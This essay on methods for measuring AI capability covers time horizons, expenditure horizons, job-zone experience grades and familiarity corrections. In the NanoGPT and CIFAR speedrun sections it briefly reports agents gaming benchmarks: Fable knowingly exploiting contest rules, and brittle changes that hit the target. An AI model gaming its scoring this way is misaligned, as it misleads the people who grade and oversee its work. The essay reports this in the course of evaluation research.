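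If success doesn't depend on job length, the slope β is zero and α/β is undefined. For example, a model that passes 40% of jobs at every length has no 50% horizon, because its curve never reaches 50%. If the slope is slightly above zero, the formula gives a horizon, but a few more successes or failures can move it from seconds to years. Evaluators should therefore check the slope before reporting a horizon for a new field. Fees also depend on things other than hours, such as urgency and the client's budget, so the SWE-Lancer result is weaker evidence against using human time than it would be if someone had timed engineers on the jobs.

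Even within AI research, success rates vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed without help at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models.

OpenAI also reports success rates by estimated task length. In October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two rates, with each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. A curve based on only two bands is uncertain, but Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He estimates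 Google's at about nine minutes.

By comparison, Naam reports an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Some of the gap probably arises because METR's tasks are tidier and the people it timed had little prior context. Naam concludes that the METR chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. A more cautious reading is that the chart and the companies' figures measure different work against different people, and that the companies' figures are more relevant to AI research inside a company.

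### Measuring models against human reliability

People fail too, so a fixed success rate may be an odd standard. METR's own baseliners have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, and many recent models already have longer ones.

One could instead define a model's horizon as the longest task at which it is at least as reliable as people, which is where the model's curve meets the human curve. If the baseliners' curve has a slope of 0.3, half that of the four-hour model in the example, the model is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than 10.7 hours. That is its human-relative horizon, where both succeed about 30% of the time.

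This measure is attractive because it shows whether the machine does better than the person available, which is what an employer would want to know. It also grows very quickly as the two curves become similar in slope. If the model's curve flattened to a slope of 0.3 and its 50% horizon stayed at four hours, the curves would never meet. The model would then have an infinite horizon even though it failed at most long tasks, because people would fail at even more of them.

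METR's reservation about the 1.5-hour figure, that its pay scheme encouraged people to give up, applies fully here. If people paid to persist had a 50% horizon of eight hours, with the same slope of 0.3, the model's human-relative horizon would drop from 10.7 hours to 2. The ordinary 50% horizon would not change unless the new incentives also changed how long successful attempts took. A human-relative horizon would be useful, but evaluators would first need baseliners who fail only when they cannot do the task.

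### The objection to the 50% bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts for the sake of argument that METR made its chart carefully, but objects that a 50% success threshold does not address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. He also rejects the claim that Claude Mythos Preview "broke" the chart by solving nearly everything on it. He says it did so only at the 50% level, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% and still more at 95%.

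The model's 80% horizon is four hours, which leaves plenty of room below METR's 16-hour limit. Under the formula, two models that both have a 50% horizon of four hours can have different horizons at another required success rate.

| Required success rate | Horizon with slope 0.6 | Horizon with slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 48 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 95% | 8 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
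| 99% | 71 seconds | 5 seconds |

The last row also shows why METR does not publish a 99% horizon. A modest difference in slope changes the answer by a factor of 14, and the formula extrapolates from a curve fitted mostly to much longer tasks. METR says that an accurate measurement would need many more very short tasks, which would be hard to time reliably. If even 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect model could not reach 99%. These faults do little damage at 50%, where each attempt is also more informative because its result is least predictable.

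These are good reasons for measuring at 50%, but whether a 50% success rate is good enough for a user depends on how much effort it takes to check the work and how much harm a mistake would do. A programmer who can test a model's code in a minute may find it useful even if it fails half the time. In other work a single error can do lasting harm, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledged, as Nathan Witkin points out in Transformer, that very few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes.

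Marcus would also credit much of the recent improvement to the tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code, more than to larger models. METR's measurements cannot show whether this is right, because METR tests each model together with software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR chooses that software for each model after trial runs on a small set of tasks. A time horizon therefore measures the model and its software together, and the same model could have a shorter one with worse software.

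## Comparing people and AI at equal budgets

Measuring a time horizon requires tasks with a clear point of completion, which many research problems lack. An engineer trying to speed up a training program can make some progress in an afternoon and more in a month, and stops when further gains no longer justify the work. METR's eight-hour task on share trading has a target of a 30-fold speed-up. If that is the passing mark, an agent that achieves a 29-fold speed-up gets the same score as one that does nothing.

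For problems like this, an evaluator can plot score against the time or money spent, with one curve for people and one for the agent. METR (2026) observes that a single score is enough if the curve soon flattens. If it keeps rising, the score depends on the budget the evaluator chose, and whether the person or the agent did better may depend on it too.

### Where the curves crossed

RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) was an early test of this kind. Its problems include writing a fast program for a graphics chip and using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and compared them with attempts by agents built on the models of the time.

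With a total of two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32-hour budget combined separate, shorter attempts. METR warns in its note that several short attempts are not equivalent to one long one, since a person who expects to have a week will plan differently from one who expects to have a day.

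In *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research, people took longer to overtake the AI, passing OpenAI's model o1 after 24 hours. o1 did most of its useful work in the first hour and then levelled off. The eight people, who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning, started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent the rest of their budget on retries, debugging and experiments much like earlier ones.

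Models have improved a lot since RE-Bench came out, but later results on it are hard to compare with the original ones. Kwa and colleagues used pass-or-fail results, which do not show whether people would still outperform models if both had 32 hours.

Newer tests suggest that the point at which people overtake AI has moved, and on some problems may have disappeared. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave people and models the same eight machine learning problems and up to 40 hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip used to train AI models. The person or model under test designed the experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did better on average than the best human attempts.

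Some recent models also keep improving for longer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs on a problem with a known human record. Claude Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap between the starting point and that record in its first 24 hours, and 82% by the end of a run that lasted nearly nine days. Prime Intellect conducted these runs itself, and they don't show whether the model or people cost less, because the cost of the human record is missing.

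### Equal hours, equal computing or equal money

The choice of budget can change the result. Jaffe and Sherburn gave Opus 5.5 and human experts the same computing time, but the average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The model might have done even better with a budget of $9,123 per run.

Agents did better than people in a project described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Two researchers spent about a week on an open problem in AI safety and achieved 23% of the possible improvement. Agents achieved 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. At $150 an hour, the researchers' time, about 80 hours in total, would cost about $12,000. The agents used about ten times as many hours but only about one and a half times as much money. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the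 result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Money is the natural unit of comparison for a company deciding whether to hire a researcher or run more agents. Cost also matters when interpreting the 50% time horizon, which leaves out what the agent's attempt costs. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that agents' costs are growing faster than their horizons, in which case part of the apparent progress comes from higher spending. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of the human cost, and finds that this share has not risen. This eases the concern for tasks with a defined end, but on open-ended problems an agent's costs can keep growing for as long as it is allowed to run.

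### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon on a problem, which is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

The calculation starts by converting everything into dollars: people's hours at a market wage, the computing that experiments use, and the fees for running the AI model. The evaluator then estimates how much improvement people get for each amount of money, and draws the same curve for the agent by recording its best result at each level of spending. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the person's, the horizon is the largest x at which

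s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Suppose a person makes a program 1% faster for every $2,500, and an agent makes it 1% faster for $500 and then finds no further speedup. The agent is ahead at a budget of $1,000, because a person with that much money would gain only 0.4%. The two are level at $2,500, which is the expenditure horizon.

Spending $2,500 on this agent would still be wasteful. The company should stop it at $500 and hire a person for the next improvement, which saves $2,000 on the first 1%. METR calls this $2,000 the cost saving and thinks it reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the expenditure horizon does, but finds the horizon easier to describe and estimate.

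Running the agent a second time does not avoid the limit. According to METR, this is because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run finds most of them. For the same reason, an agent will have a shorter horizon on a program that other agents have already worked on.

### The NanoGPT study

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

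To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They had spent 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six records METR could check, and after correction they came to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

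Six AI models then worked alone from record 78, set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of $0. The other four ranged from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, at $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had $2,300. Those two models' final programs were about 1.5% and 1% faster than the record, respectively, equivalent to one or two human contributions. METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the contest, into which people have put about $250,000 of labour.

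METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. In Prime Intellect's runs on a different version of the contest, Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, so METR's dollar figures are probably out of date for the best models.

### Gains that disappear

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR ran their programs again. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will tend to pick one that was fast by chance. GPT-5.5 produced roughly 650 versions in its run. If the random variation were typically 0.3%, timing that many equally fast programs once each would produce an apparent gain of about 0.9%. METR told the agents to confirm promising results with eight runs, and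 afterwards ran each program at least 40 more times if the agent claimed progress.

A real speed-up can also come from changes that aren't worth keeping. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes he would accept. He would have rejected the rest as brittle, including one that stopped updating part of the model just before it reached the target. He called much of the acceptable work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less likely than people's changes to help with other models. METR counts all of the measured speed-up in its headline horizons, including the part he would reject.

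Fable is more skilled but raises the same problem. According to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, it beat the human record by 7.6% in a contest to train an image classifier, after Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had failed to improve on that record. But it exploited the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade its work to separate the real gains from the rest.

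### What the human work cost

The human side of the comparison is even less certain because most of the work does not appear in the final code. One contributor spent 25 hours on a record, about 20 of them on ideas that failed. Another record took three days and about 30 ideas, most of which did not work.

The interviews capture failures on the way to a record but miss other effort. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about the contest, which METR left out of the hours it counted for individual records. Spread over his 18 records, that adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24-hour average from the interviews. METR's main text describes such background work as only several days, so the right correction is unclear. The estimate also omits the research behind ideas that contributors took from published papers and the time spent by people who tried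 but never set a record, much as METR's task times omit failed attempts.

METR charged the agents for every failed experiment, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. It ignored the contributors' own computing costs, but these were less than a tenth of the value of their labour. On balance, the comparison probably understates both the cost of the human work and the agents' horizons.

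METR recalculated the horizons with different human costs. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost of a 1% gain gives the agent's speed-up at the point where the curves crossed.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12% faster) | $160 (0.16% faster) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.3% faster) | $2,300 (0.9% faster) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.4% faster) | $9,400 (0.9% faster) |

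METR expects errors in the human cost to affect the horizon's dollar value more than the speed-up. That is true if human work cost more than $2,500 per 1%, since the agents had almost stopped improving by then. If human work cost much less, both the horizon and the speed-up nearly vanish, and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of Opus 4.8. The horizon is least stable when the two curves are close together, because a small change in either curve can move the crossing a long way.

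### Results far above the human reference

On one Anthropic test, AI agents now perform well above the human reference result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

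We can't tell how many days of human work the 52-fold result is worth, because we have only one point on the human curve, a fourfold speed-up in four to eight hours. If every further doubling took as long as each of the first two, a person would need 11 to 23 hours to reach 52-fold. If the speed-up instead grew by the same amount each hour, they would need 68 to 136 hours. People might also run out of ideas at 20-fold and never reach 52-fold. The result does support the claim that Mythos Preview can do more on this task than a skilled person does in a working day.

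The number also depends on how slow the original code was. Anthropic advises readers not to anchor on it or treat it as a real-world training speed-up, and considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with the human mark. The best agent gained 1.5% in the NanoGPT study, which involved much the same kind of work on code that people had already made many times faster. Beating the human mark on this task also does not mean that a model can replace a researcher. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a later model, Anthropic reports that the model does not seem close to being able to substitute for the company's research staff.

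When an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross, so there is no expenditure horizon. An evaluator can still compare what each side spends to reach the same score. If a person takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold improvement, that time costs $600 to $1,200 at METR's wage. An agent that reached the same score for $20 would be 30 to 60 times cheaper, regardless of how much it improved afterwards.

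Jaffe and Sherburn use a similar ratio, with computing time in place of money. If an expert needs 40 hours on the chip to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. For Opus 5.5 they estimate 2.3, with a range of 1.2 to 4.4. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while in the same runs their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months. Where the curves are nearly flat, a slightly better researcher reaches a given score much sooner, so a modest gain in the quality of the work can produce a very large gain in the multiplier.

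## Grading tasks by training and years of experience

An experience grade rates a task by how long a person has to train before attempting it. The hours a task takes and its cost don't measure this training time. Governments graded jobs this way long before AI evaluators did, but they built their scales for whole occupations, so the scales are hard to apply to single tasks.

### Scales for human jobs

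The US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* rated jobs by Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP), the time a typical worker needs to learn a job well enough for average performance. According to O\*NET OnLine's *Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP)*, this time includes training at school, at work or in the military, but not orientation to a new job.

The Foreign Labor Certification Data Center lists the scale's nine levels. Level 1 is a short demonstration, and level 2 is up to a month of training. The upper limits for levels 3 to 8 are three months, six months, one year, two years, four years and ten years, and level 9 is anything longer. After level 2, each limit is two to three times the one before it.

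The department later replaced the dictionary with a database called O\*NET, which originally sorted occupations into five broader groups called job zones. Rivkin and Gregory (2025) explain in *O\*NET Job Zones in Transition* that the database now combines the lowest two zones because automation and rising skill requirements had left few occupations in the lowest. O\*NET OnLine's *Job Zones* describes the four current zones.

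| Job zone | SVP | Usual preparation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Below 6 | High school diploma or less, up to a year of training | Dishwashers, security guards |
| 3 | 6 to under 7 | Vocational school, an associate's degree or experience on the job | Electricians, court reporters |
| 4 | 7 to under 8 | Bachelor's degree and several years of experience or training | Database administrators, graphic designers |
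| 5 | 8 and above | Graduate school, often with more than five years of experience | Lawyers, biologists |

The zones do not correspond exactly to years of preparation. An electrician's apprenticeship of three or four years would by itself rate SVP 7, but electricians are in zone 3. Zone 5 covers everything above four years, so it cannot separate a new PhD from a specialist with two decades of practice. An evaluator of the strongest AI systems would want the most detail in this top range.

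### How analysts assign a zone

Rivkin and Craven (2021) describe the method for the original five zones in *Procedures for O\*NET Job Zone Assignment*. Two psychologists trained in occupational analysis grade each occupation independently. They read a description of its tasks, then look at a survey of workers or experts on the education it requires. A bachelor's degree points to zone 4 and anything higher to zone 5.

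The analysts then consider related experience and on-the-job training, which can raise the zone. Experience matters more for occupations that need little schooling. They compare the resulting zone with the occupation's previous zone, with a separate federal classification and with the zones of similar occupations. They also check that it fits the career ladder, as in physical therapy, where therapists are in zone 5, assistants in zone 3 and aides in zone 2. A senior analyst settles any disagreement.

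A job zone is therefore mainly a grade for schooling, adjusted to be consistent with neighbouring jobs. It may also reflect what employers ask for more than what the work requires. If employers started requiring degrees for a job that people had always learned in six months, the zone would probably rise even though the work had not changed.

An occupation's zone can change. Microbiologists dropped from zone 5 to zone 4 in 2024, according to the National Law Review, and computer systems analysts rose from zone 3 to zone 4 in July 2026, according to the law firm Greenspoon Marder. Lawyers follow these changes because US immigration officials use the zones, including when they decide what wage an employer must offer a foreign worker. The changes also complicate AI evaluation, because a system that could do a microbiologist's work would have been at zone 5 in early 2024 and at zone 4 by the end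 of the year.

### From occupations to tasks

Lawyers are in zone 5, but a trainee could do some of a lawyer's work. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) tried to grade individual tasks. It trained a program to predict years of schooling from a task's wording, using the education levels of whole occupations as examples. Legal secretary is a 12-year occupation, but the program gave 17.7 years to one of a legal secretary's tasks, searching publications and databases for relevant laws and rulings, because it resembles what lawyers do.

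By this estimate, the average task in the US economy needs 13.2 years of schooling, and the average task people use Claude for needs 14.4. The method misses skills people learn outside school. Anthropic's example is connecting wires to circuit breakers, which gets a low schooling estimate but which the economists Autor and Thompson would class as highly expert work.

AI research is especially hard to grade from a general list of occupations. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, points out that the closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". Its first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI proposes more than sixty narrower tasks, such as monitoring training runs, and rates each by how far current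 AI automates it. If someone also graded those tasks by preparation time, the two ratings would show whether AI is taking over the work that people learn fastest.

### Schooling needed to read a request

The Economic Index's second schooling estimate is easy to misread. For a large sample of conversations, Claude estimates how many years of education a person would need to understand the user's request. Requests about software development average 13.8 years, and requests about managing everyday life average a little over nine.

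Understanding a request is much easier than carrying it out. The engineer in the first section needed ten years' experience to repair a training run, but could have described the fault in a sentence that a school leaver would understand. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic calls the measure a "reading level", which is a better name.

Anthropic checked the estimate against a human researcher's judgement on a small set of conversations, and found that the estimate rises with the share of workers in an occupation who have a degree. It claims only that the measure is directionally accurate. The average also depends on who is using Claude. It fell from 12.2 years in November 2025 to 11.9 in February 2026. Anthropic reports in its March edition that more casual users joined in that period and asked about things like sport and home maintenance, so the fall is not evidence of a decline in the model's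 ability.

Claude's success rate barely changes with the level of schooling a task requires. In ordinary Claude conversations, it was 70% for tasks below high school level and 66% for college-level ones. This is weak evidence that required schooling doesn't affect AI's success, because Claude judged its own success and users may not bring it tasks they expect it to fail. The same problem affects Anthropic's comparison of success rates with completion time. Among requests that software sends to Claude directly, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on those that would take five hours or more. It fell much more slowly in ordinary conversations, where users can correct Claude as they go.

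### From apprentice to expert

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, grades individual cybersecurity tasks by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses four grades, from novice to expert. An apprentice-level task requires less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically requires more than ten.

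In late 2023, models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By the time of the report, the best models succeeded at half of them on average. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task.

A person who could do work that takes ten years to learn would rarely fail at work that takes less than one. Models had begun to do some of the ten-year work while still failing half of the tasks that take less than a year to learn, which suggests that AISI's grades rank tasks less reliably for models than for people. Completing an expert-level task is also different from being an expert, because an expert would be expected to complete most such tasks.

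AISI also rated tasks in its cyber collection by completion time, as estimated by experts. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's May 2026 update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that by February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

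Four grades cannot produce a doubling time because the distances between them are undefined. Grades can show that progress has happened but are a poor basis for extrapolating it.

The most direct way to check a grade would be to give the task to people with different amounts of experience. Suppose 10% of people with one year of experience succeed, 65% of those with three years and 70% of those with ten. If an expert had graded the task at ten years because the people who usually do it have that much experience, these results would show that the grade should be closer to three.

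### Who counts as an expert

OpenAI used seniority in another way when it built GDPval (2025), a test based on real work products from 44 occupations. It recruited professionals with at least four years of experience, and an average of 14, to write the tasks. The writers' experience doesn't show how much experience each task requires. A lawyer with 14 years of experience, for example, might well submit a contract that a second-year colleague could have drafted.

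Evaluators also mean quite different people when they compare AI with skilled professionals or experts.

| Measure | Reference people |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | About five years of experience on average |
| AISI's expert-level cyber tasks | Typically more than ten years |
| AISI's chemistry and biology questions | A PhD or an equivalent, such as four years in biosecurity policy |
| GDPval | At least four years, 14 on average |

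A model could be equally capable on two of these tests yet match the experts on only one. The label also doesn't show how well the experts did. AISI made its biology and chemistry questions difficult on purpose, and its PhD-level experts scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions.

### Do years measure skill?

Research on hiring suggests that years of experience are a weak guide to how well someone works. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge et al., 2019) combined 81 studies of the experience people had before they joined an employer. The correlation between this experience and later job performance was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so experience accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in performance. The correlation with performance in training was slightly higher, at 0.11.

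Older reviews found stronger relationships, partly because they included time in the current job. People in a job learn about their employer as well as their profession, so those studies mix the effects of onboarding and preparation. In *The Relationship between Work Experience and Job Performance* (1995), Quiñones, Ford and Teachout found an average correlation of 0.27, which rose to 0.43 when researchers measured experience by the amount of work done instead of the time spent doing it. One engineer with ten years' experience may have handled five serious faults and another fifty, but grading by years would rate them equally.

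McDaniel, Schmidt and Hunter (1988), in *Job Experience Correlates of Job Performance*, found that experience correlates most strongly with performance among workers with little experience and in jobs that make few intellectual demands. Neither condition applies to the senior engineers and researchers against whom AI developers measure their systems.

Studies of programmers have produced similar results. Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister ran programming contests among professional developers and reported in *Peopleware* (1987) that those with ten years of experience did no better than those with two, and that only people who had used their programming language for less than six months did noticeably worse. In *Empirical evaluation of the effects of experience on code quality and programmer productivity* (2017), Dieste and colleagues analysed ten experiments with students and professionals. They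 found that years of programming in industry had no effect on code quality or speed, but programming experience at university and familiarity with the tools helped.

These studies don't prove that preparation is unnecessary, because the people in them had already learned enough to be hired or to enter a contest, and the programmers worked on short exercises that most of them could finish. An experience grade implies that people without the preparation could not do the task at all. Correlating performance with years of practice among qualified surgeons would likewise not show whether surgeons need training. The research gives good reason to doubt that a ten-year task differs much from a five-year one, but much less reason to doubt that either differs from a task anyone can learn in a week.

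### Why the tenth year adds less than the first

A learning curve shows how performance changes with practice. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright described one for aircraft factories, where the labour needed for each aircraft fell by about 20% every time total production doubled. Individuals often follow a similar pattern when they practise a skill, and a common formula for it is

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

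where T(n) is the time a task takes after n units of practice and b sets how quickly people improve. A 20% reduction per doubling means that b is about 0.32.

If a worker gets the same amount of practice each year, a task that takes her 100 minutes after one year takes 80 after two, 64 after four and 51 after eight. The second year saves 20 minutes, but the tenth saves less than two. A scale with equal steps in years would therefore exaggerate the differences between senior people. SVP's steps fit this pattern much better because they roughly double each time.

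Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reached a similar conclusion about whole jobs in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). They found that performance rises fairly steadily for about the first five years and then levels off.

Long experience should matter most for expertise that comes from having seen rare events. Suppose a fault occurs at random, on average once every five years. An engineer has an 18% chance of having seen it after one year and an 86% chance after ten, but the tenth year adds only three percentage points. The veteran's advantage would disappear if someone had written down the fault and its solution where a newcomer could find them.

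Differences in who stays can also distort comparisons between beginners and veterans, as Anthropic's March data on people learning to use Claude illustrate. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about five percentage points more often than newer users, and still did three to four points better when Anthropic compared similar tasks. They may have learned from practice, or people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, leaving the more successful ones in the sample. Bad engineers leave their profession too, so veterans can look better than beginners even if nobody improves. Promotion has the opposite effect when it moves the best people out of the job.

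### Preparation time for a machine

People prepare for a job through reading, instruction and practice, and these don't transfer to AI equally well. A language model is trained on far more textbooks and manuals than any professional has read, but on much less of what people learn by doing a job for years, because most of that is never written down. If two tasks each take a person eight years to learn, one could be easy for a model and the other hard, depending on how the person spent those years.

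AISI's biology results fit this account. The best models scored up to 60% higher than PhD holders on open-ended questions, but models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA, from start to finish. They could find the sequences they needed but sometimes failed to join them in the right order. Plasmid design is done entirely on a computer, so a lack of hands-on laboratory skill does not explain the failure.

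Workers' own impressions are consistent with this. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June Economic Index, people with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that depends on judgement and understanding context. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers may have built up tacit knowledge that is hard for AI to reproduce. They may also have different duties, such as managing people, or a higher opinion of their own skills.

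Developers train models on large numbers of programming and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and a model can make more attempts in training than a person could in a lifetime. So in fields with automatic checks, the time people need to prepare for a task should be a particularly bad guide to how hard the task is for AI. Preparation time may be a better guide where feedback arrives months later or depends on an expert's opinion.

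An evaluator could record education, related experience and on-the-job training separately, as the questionnaire behind the job zones does, which has one question on each. A task that needs eight years of study and no practice would then get a different rating from one that needs a month of study and eight years of practice. The analysts lose that distinction when they combine the answers into a single zone.

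### Reasons to keep the scale

An experience grade reflects expertise that completion time does not measure, even if the evaluator can only tell a week of preparation from a year, or a year from several. Expertise also remains valuable to people who work with AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, found that the more a user knew about the subject, the more work the agent did for each instruction.

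Preparation time also gives a rough idea of how many people could do a task before AI could. This matters most for misuse. An AI system that carries out an attack mainly saves attackers time if the attack takes 20 hours and anyone can learn it in a week. If the attack takes 20 minutes but requires ten years of training, the system could let many more people carry it out. AISI warns that some of the barriers that have limited risky research to trained specialists are eroding. In one of its studies, people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.

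Policymakers can also understand an experience grade without training in statistics, which is part of the appeal of capability thresholds that refer to a mid-career engineer. A minister who has never heard of a 50% time horizon will know roughly what it means for a model to do work that normally takes ten years to learn. But she may imagine a system able to replace a person with ten years' experience, when it may have completed only a single task at that level. Evaluators can make this mistake less likely by giving the success rate at every grade, including the lowest.

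## Correcting for familiarity with the project

METR's baseline times include the time people spend getting familiar with each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who had worked on the same code for a year might need much less. Self-contained tasks limit this difference, but most work inside a company isn't self-contained. An employer who wants to know how much time an AI system would save has to compare it with employees who already know the project.

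### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues used five issues (requests for a fix) from one of METR's internal code repositories to measure the effect of familiarity. One issue described two unrelated jobs, so they split it to make six tasks. The staff who maintain the code took between 5 and 235 minutes on each task. The paper gives contractors' times for four of the six.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
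|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1: a missing file stops a program | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Issue 8: change a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Issue 11: add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 0.75 |

Maintainers scored each solution as if a colleague had submitted it. A score of 1 means they would accept it as it was, 0.75 means they would accept it despite small flaws, and 0.25 means it needed changes first. The low end of METR's "5 to 18 times" comes from a contractor whose solution was not acceptable. On the three tasks with acceptable solutions, contractors took 14 to 19 times as long as maintainers.

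The researchers also gave the issues to three models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and much lower than the maintainers' times would. No model managed to add the comments in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer did it in less than five minutes. Contractors often didn't know the tools, whereas the models knew them but got lost in the larger codebase.

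Dividing a time horizon by the ratio of contractors' time to maintainers' time converts it into maintainers' time. A horizon of 8 contractor-hours becomes 96 minutes at a ratio of 5 and about 27 minutes at a ratio of 18. A manager who took "eight hours" to mean a day of her own engineers' work would overestimate the system by the same factor.

The correction applies when an agent is compared with engineers working on their own code. A company choosing between an agent and a freelancer doesn't need it, because neither knows the code at the start. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times and offsets some of the effect of unfamiliarity. A company whose engineers know the code well but are otherwise average would therefore need a smaller correction.

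Four pairs of times from one repository are too few to establish a general factor. The maintainers' times are all multiples of five minutes, so they are probably rounded. If the maintainer really spent three minutes on issue 1, the ratio would be 27, and if he spent seven, it would be 12. The longest task with a contractor's time took a maintainer only 20 minutes, and the 235-minute task has no contractor's time.

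The ratios also reflect both onboarding and gaps in preparation. Some contractors had to look up DVC, the program the project used to manage its data, which is part of onboarding. Others had to remind themselves what bootstrapping was, a standard statistical method that a better-prepared person would already have known. The issues also favoured insiders. Issue 8, for example, has only a title and one sentence.

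### Whether the penalty shrinks on longer tasks

Forecasters disagree about whether to apply the same ratio to tasks that take weeks. Suppose an engineer who knows a large program well needs a month to add a feature. A newcomer might need two months, or perhaps six in a difficult field, because he would learn the code as he went and use what he had learned for the rest of the job. Eighteen months is hard to believe. On this view, the ratio in METR's study is so high because the contractors did all that learning for a five-minute fix.

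In METR's timings, the contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, although one task was four times as long as the others. The extra time looks more like a fixed addition of about 80 minutes than a constant multiple of the maintainers' time, and the two assumptions give very different corrections.

| Contractor's time | Maintainer's time, constant ratio of 5 to 18 | Maintainer's time, fixed charge of 80 minutes |
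|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 to 24 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 8 hours | 27 to 96 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| 40 hours | 2.2 to 8 hours | 38.7 hours |

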